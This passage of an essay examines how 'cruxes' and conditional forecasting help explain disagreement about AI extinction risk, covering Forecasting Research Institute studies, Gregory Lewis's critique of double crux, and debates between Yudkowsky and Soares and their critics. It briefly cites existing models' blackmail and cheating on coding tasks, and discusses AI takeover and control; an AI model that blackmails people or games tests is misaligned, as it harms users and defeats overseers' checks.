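Yael's and Blake's forecasts now differ by 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change. If METR didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combine Yael's and Blake's probabilities into a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, and estimate that learning the answer would narrow the gap by 5.35% on average, or a little over one point.

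That average hides a difference between what Blake and Yael expect. Under Blake's probabilities, the expected gap once the answer is known is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks METR will probably find nothing and Yael will become less worried. Under Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, so she has no reason to expect the best crux in the study to bring her closer to Blake.

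Some familiar topics mattered even less. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast at all on learning whether American economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030, or whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models. Participants disagreed about what much faster growth, above 15% worldwide in some year before 2070, would mean. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. The argument for less danger was that such growth might mean people had learned to control very capable AI.

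Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Ngo, Soares, Christiano and Shah, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The answer to this second question would not change the median skeptic's forecast, and the question widened the expected gap between the groups more than any other.

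If researchers you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so having this as a crux doesn't have to mean that you simply follow your friends. But the other side learns very little about your reasons from it. Shlegeris relied on Soares's judgment in a similar way, and he had left that off his list.

### Why did they still disagree?

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem. When they asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar answers. Events before 2030 did not explain most of the disagreement either. The researchers found more support for two other explanations: the groups had different expectations about the longer term, and they trusted different kinds of evidence.

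Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their forecasts of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being, were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

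Those two totals are close, but the groups differed on timing. The concerned group placed 35 percentage points of its risk before 2100, and the skeptics placed only 7.6. The totals also depend on how the outcome is defined. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind, and asked whether AI would count as the main force if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests. But the disagreement remained under a looser definition of catastrophe. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the skeptics gave 1%.

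The disagreement about evidence resembles the one between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

Researchers can reach a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map arguments that supporters and critics of AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. If so, searching for cruxes may be more useful to someone trying to understand a debate than to the people having it.

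### Can interviews produce better questions?

Knowing their cruxes might help people decide what to watch for, even if it doesn't bring them together. McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews about cruxes produce more informative questions than the ones people already forecast. They asked each interviewee for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The interviews resulted in 75 questions, and eight superforecasters were then asked how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimates.

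Both studies score a question by its value of information, which weights each possible change of mind by its probability. To compare people who start from very different forecasts, they express this value as a percentage of the maximum possible, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. These percentages look low even for useful questions. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the risk at 20% and would move to 28% if an event with a 35% chance happened, or to 15.7% if it didn't. That question scores only about 2% because the scale is logarithmic. On the simpler measure of expected shift, it would score about 17%.

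McCaslin and colleagues compared a selection of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = .025; chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). Across all dates, nine of their 13 questions were more informative than each of the ten platform questions. Among questions due to be answered between 2050 and 2070, theirs were 11 times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

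The result is encouraging but easier to achieve than it sounds. People on forecasting platforms choose questions because they find them interesting, not because the answers bear on extinction, and the best platform question scored only 0.28%. The best interview question scored 6.34%, but it asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, which is already close to the catastrophe itself. A more practical question, which scored 3.55%, asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of parts of normal life, such as bank accounts, elections or the internet, by 2030. All of these scores came from eight forecasters who were fairly skeptical about AI risk.

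### Do people change their minds when they said they would?

Every score in these two studies depends on people predicting their own reactions, and the adversarial collaboration gives some reasons to doubt those predictions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of attention from policymakers.

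Their answers could also change with more thought. One question was what they would conclude if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes, the concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe in that case was 37%, well above their forecast if the events did not happen. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below their forecast if the events did not happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Presumably, some people saw the deaths as proof of danger, and others expected them to frighten governments into action.

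In the interview study, by contrast, experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of normal life on a large scale. When a reader asked why such a warning would not prompt a useful response, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that these experts might expect a weaker reaction to this kind of harm than to deaths. Whether a crux raises or lowers a forecast can therefore depend on how the question is worded, or on whether people spend another 50 minutes thinking about it.

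McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the forecasters as questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. That would be a much better test than asking them whether the exercise was useful. It would also show which group's forecasts up to 2030 were more accurate, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should increase trust in that group's forecast for 2100.

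In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, so both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer. That is a modest reason to trust the experts more about the speed of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not.

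## When does talk of cruxes take the place of evidence?

When someone names a crux, other people learn which question matters to that person, but nothing about the answer. People can also name cruxes they don't have. In October 2017 Gregory Lewis argued that this must be common, because most well-supported beliefs have no crux.

Lewis's examples were his own views on whether God exists, whether MIRI was doing good work and whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax. His confidence in each view came from the balance of many considerations. Even if he became convinced that the argument from evil failed (the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering), he would still expect to be fairly skeptical about God.

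Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim, then finds three independent considerations that each favor it by 3 to 1. The odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a credence of 96%. If one consideration turns out to be irrelevant, the odds fall to 9 to 1, or 90%. Even if it turns out to count against the claim by 3 to 1, the credence only drops to 75%. So none of the three is a crux, even though together they are the person's whole case.

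Losing one can still matter a lot. It raises the chance that the claim is false from 3.6% to 10%, and if the claim is that an AI system is safe, that increase could determine whether anyone should use it. Lewis similarly says that the difference between 51% and near-certainty usually matters more than the difference between 49% and 51%.

If cruxes are rare, cruxes shared by two people must be rarer. Lewis had bet money with another researcher, Carl Shulman, about the quality of MIRI's research. Lewis expected that losing would change his mind substantially, but Shulman might lose and still think well of MIRI. People also often agree on which side a consideration supports but disagree about how strongly it does so. For example, one atheist may find the argument from evil overwhelming while another finds it merely persuasive. Lewis thought most disagreements among the best reasoners he knew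 were of this kind.

He preferred the way very good philosophers argue. Each person offers the considerations that most influence their view, and the two rank these by how much discussing them is likely to change either person's credence. They work down the list and stop when reading a book would teach them more. No consideration has to be decisive or matter equally to both people.

### A consistency test

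Lewis's test relies on the strict definition of a crux, under which it is inconsistent to be more confident of a belief B than of its crux C, so P(C) ≥ P(B).

For example, someone might be 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad, and say their crux is that it would cause a recession, which they consider 60% likely. By their own account, raising taxes would not be bad without a recession, so they should be at most 60% sure that it would be bad. Since they are 90% sure, they must have other reasons. The limit is lower when a view has several cruxes, because all of them have to be true. Someone who gives three independent cruxes 80% each can be at most 51% sure of the view.

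Lewis offered to bet, at odds of 5 to 1 in the other side's favor, that more than a quarter of stated cruxes would fail. Dan, of CFAR, replied that he was not sure the prediction was wrong but that CFAR could not collect the data just then, and nobody seems to have run the test.

Some people who use "crux" in an ordinary way would fail the strict version of the test. If "I would change my mind" only means that their credence in B would fall to 50% or below, then someone who gives C a 60% chance can consistently give B up to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. The person in the tax example fails either way, but someone who was 75% sure of B would fail only the strict version.

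Passing the test doesn't show much either, especially when the conclusion is unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, Yael passes because she thought her best crux was more likely than a catastrophe. But learning that the crux was false would have lowered her forecast by only a few points.

Inconsistent estimates can at least prompt someone to think again. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* gives the example of an expert who first puts a claim at 10%, then estimates how a related event would affect it, and finds that those answers imply 13%. The method does not force the numbers to agree. If thinking about a question changes someone's estimate, that is a sign that the question is informative.

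### Replies to Lewis

The arithmetic above assumes that the considerations are independent, but Eli Tyre replied that they often aren't. Tyre has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science. If Tyre turned out to be standing on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant at once. Similarly, if the three considerations count only if some shared assumption is true, giving up that assumption returns the credence from 96% to 50%.

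So a belief with many reasons behind it can still have a crux. Tyre thinks this happens surprisingly often, particularly when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do, but concedes it may only seem common to someone who is looking for it. The shared assumption can also be hard to notice. Tyre describes a person who accepted all the evidence about the harm global warming would do and still saw little point in cutting emissions. They turned out to expect warming so bad that only geoengineering could help.

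Another reply was that the idea of a crux "degrades gracefully". If a dozen reasons favor ordering pizza and none is decisive, people can still ask which one would change the odds most. Lewis thought this was sensible but no longer double crux. He is right about the definition, but asking that question keeps most of the practical value and is close to what his philosophers do. It can't create a decisive consideration where none exists, though. In the example with three considerations, all three tie, and disproving any one of them leaves the person at 90%.

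A third commenter suggested bundling small reasons into one larger claim. The claim "the evidence as a whole favors B" would be a crux for B, but it is no easier to check than B itself. Lewis also pointed out that many combinations of small changes would shift a belief by the same amount, so there is no obvious bundle to discuss.

Sabien defended the search for cruxes partly by arguing that most people usually hold a belief for one main reason and add the others later as justification. Sabien also thought that looking for cruxes teaches good habits better than direct instruction does. If people know that an experiment is about their breathing, they breathe strangely, so an experimenter might tell them it is about arithmetic. Similarly, people who are trying to find a crux may become more curious and open-minded than people who have been told to be.

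Lewis accepted that an exercise can be useful without resembling expert performance, as scales are for musicians. Whether looking for cruxes is useful is an empirical question, and CFAR's informal comparison could not separate its effect from the effects of the other things its instructors taught. Lewis also worried that it might teach people to look for a single reason when they should weigh many. One commenter had the opposite impression, though it was also only an impression, that people's views sounded less monolithic once they started looking for cruxes.

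If Sabien is right about how people form beliefs, the technique should help careful reasoners least, and Sabien did predict that typical LessWrong readers would get less from it than typical CFAR participants. Lewis concluded that if people who reason well about a subject rarely have a single crux, finding one should worry you and prompt you to check whether experts also think the question depends on it.

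### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

One commenter traced the dispute to a distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), from GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess about each part, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several perspectives, work out what to do according to each, and limit the influence of the less reliable ones. Shlegeris's five beliefs about his job are a clear case of sequence thinking. Each belief in such a sequence is a crux, while a conclusion reached through cluster thinking may not have any.

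GiveWell compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates for various doubts. Two successive cuts of 50% leave a quarter of the vaccine charity's original estimate. Successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave one part in 8,000 of the space charity's. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and a guess about the value of all future lives can easily be that high. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one uncertain point in the space charity's favor, and gives more weight to expert opinion and the track record of similar charities.

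Long chains of reasoning are also fragile. GiveWell's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). It has ten steps, and Hanson gives each a probability of 50 to 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, or if he left out a step that unlikely, his conclusion is badly wrong however carefully he estimated the rest.

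GiveWell considers sequence thinking better for discussion and for generating ideas, because it makes assumptions visible, and cluster thinking better for choosing what to do. If that is right, cruxes are most useful while people are exploring a disagreement and least reliable when they have to decide. The difference also explains some frustrating arguments about AI, in which a sequence thinker says that nobody has found a flaw in a chain of reasoning that leads to catastrophe, and a cluster thinker agrees but barely changes their mind. GiveWell advises the sequence thinker to make the argument less uncertain, since showing that it has no obvious flaw won't be enough.

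Cluster thinking has a weakness too, because it limits the influence of uncertain arguments even when they are correct. And using a single model doesn't have to produce false cruxes. One attendee at an Effective Altruism Global conference kept hearing that some policy success would be worthless unless people also solved a harder problem, but could easily imagine the policy mattering a great deal even if the harder effort failed. Someone replied that a sequence thinker could add that possibility to the model. That seems right, and it suggests asking, for any supposed crux, whether there is another way to reach the same result.

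### From a crux to evidence

Informative questions are not especially hard to write. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* describes a 2023 forecasting event where some participants wrote questions bearing on long-range forecasts, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Others judged the questions by how much the answers would affect their forecasts, without knowing that a version of GPT-3.5 had written some of them. On average, they found the model's questions more informative than the participants' questions. The contest was very small, but the model did well at a task that didn't require knowing any of the answers.

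If Ana and Ben agree that a catastrophe depends on whether training gives AI systems harmful goals, they know what to investigate, but their agreement gives them no reason to think such goals are more or less likely. To judge that, they need evidence, meaning an observation that is more probable if one answer is true than if the other is.

Evidence on some cruxes is very hard to get. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, claims that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have goals alien to ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the theory behind this claim makes no testable predictions about weaker systems. They don't discuss cruxes as such, but the claim is an obvious one. They also have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company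 Mechanize, whose work critics consider dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts by existing models as behavior that alien drives would produce. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are all distinctly human. But neither explanation seems to rule much out, because a theory of human drives can account for blackmail, flattery and bigotry after the fact about as easily as a theory of alien drives can. These cases would be better evidence if each side had said beforehand which behaviors its theory made unlikely.

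The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give an AI's good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to chatbots' friendliness, since developers trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of coworkers and none of AIs that could overpower us.

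A charge of untestability can apply to both sides. One forum writer imagines people warning that a fire will grow and kill a dog. Their warning is easy to test against the prediction that the fire will go out. It is much harder to test against the prediction that the fire will grow but the dog will somehow survive, and that prediction is just as hard to test against the warning.

Barnett and colleagues point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found and fixed problems. They expect a long middle stage in which AI is about as hard to control as Microsoft but no more able to take over the world. Developers can keep fixing problems during that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think control methods must eventually work the first time on a system that could take over the world. Progress with weak models fits both views, so it does little to settle which is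 right.

Many reassuring observations count as evidence only if today's models are a good guide to much more capable ones. Researchers can test part of that assumption by checking whether safety methods keep working from one generation of models to the next, but success so far would not include the step that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Whose crux is it?

People can also be wrong about each other's cruxes. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Scott Alexander wrote a long response. He had helped write *AI 2027*, in which progress accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer him point by point, explaining in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the cruxes he identified were quite different from theirs.

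Recursive self-improvement was a crux for Alexander, and he was surprised that they had hardly mentioned it. They thought AI researchers were nowhere near it, but said that this was not their crux. Even an AI that improved its own design would face external obstacles, such as regulations and how slowly organizations change. Yet they add in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. So it is a crux for them in the graded sense, though they don't say how much it would change their view. A probability would have made the disagreement with Alexander much clearer.

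After OpenAI released GPT-5, some readers who found it disappointing seem to have made a different mistake by moving toward Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because their case for slow change does not depend on AI's abilities reaching a limit, so one product should not have moved people much in either direction. They propose to measure when AI agents reach the abilities needed to transform particular fields. If those fields still changed slowly after that, it would be real evidence for their view.

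Two people can also agree too easily. Suppose they both base the belief on three independent considerations, but decide that the first is their crux. They investigate, find that it is worthless, and both lower their confidence to 50%. They now agree completely, but both are 40 percentage points below where their remaining evidence should put them. Lewis feared that double crux would encourage this, because agreement on the crux counts as progress even when both people have given it too much weight. Deference can also bring people together without teaching them anything new about AI. *Some “meta-cruxes” for AI x-risk debates* suggests that forecasts would become much more similar if everyone gave more weight to the views of experts and peers.

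### When people don't share a question

Looking for a double crux assumes that both people can understand the same question in the same way. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* uses the word "primitives" for the basic concepts from which people build their views. Arjun might think in terms of "institutional competence", so two questions about how a government would handle two crises seem nearly redundant to him. Bernice might have a separate concept for each crisis and consider both questions essential. If they only compare lists of important questions, they may mistake this difference in concepts for a disagreement about governments.

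Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of trained teams using software, possibly including AI, and they reject the idea that biology sets the limit on human ability. The question of whether AI will forecast better than humans therefore has at least two versions, depending on whether the humans may use such tools. A contest could settle either version, once people specify who the humans are and which tools they may use.

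Better definitions don't always help. The *AI 2027* group asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and considered their lack of concrete scenarios a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasts make sense only within the other group's worldview, because political and institutional choices could still lead to radically different futures. Asking for a more precise scenario would not resolve this disagreement, but if Narayanan and Kapoor can't say which futures their view makes unlikely, it is harder to find evidence against it.

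*The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares the two positions to the drawing that people see as a rabbit or a duck but never as both at once. It recommends examining each worldview's assumptions, values and ways of interpreting evidence separately. That can work, but disagreements about these parts may be as hard to settle as the original one. A commenter on *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* had twice tried the technique on a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare. The two people were utilitarians each time, but they still made no progress. Others replied that finding such a deep disagreement was a success, which is true if the aim was to understand each other, but it left the practical question unanswered.

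*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint paper by people who wrote the two works in its title. They still expect different things over the next decade, but they agree on much about the near term, including that AI will work mostly like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. Many of their policy priorities also match, so they could recommend some of the same measures without first settling a crux. But where both groups expect the same thing, seeing it happen can't show which worldview is right.
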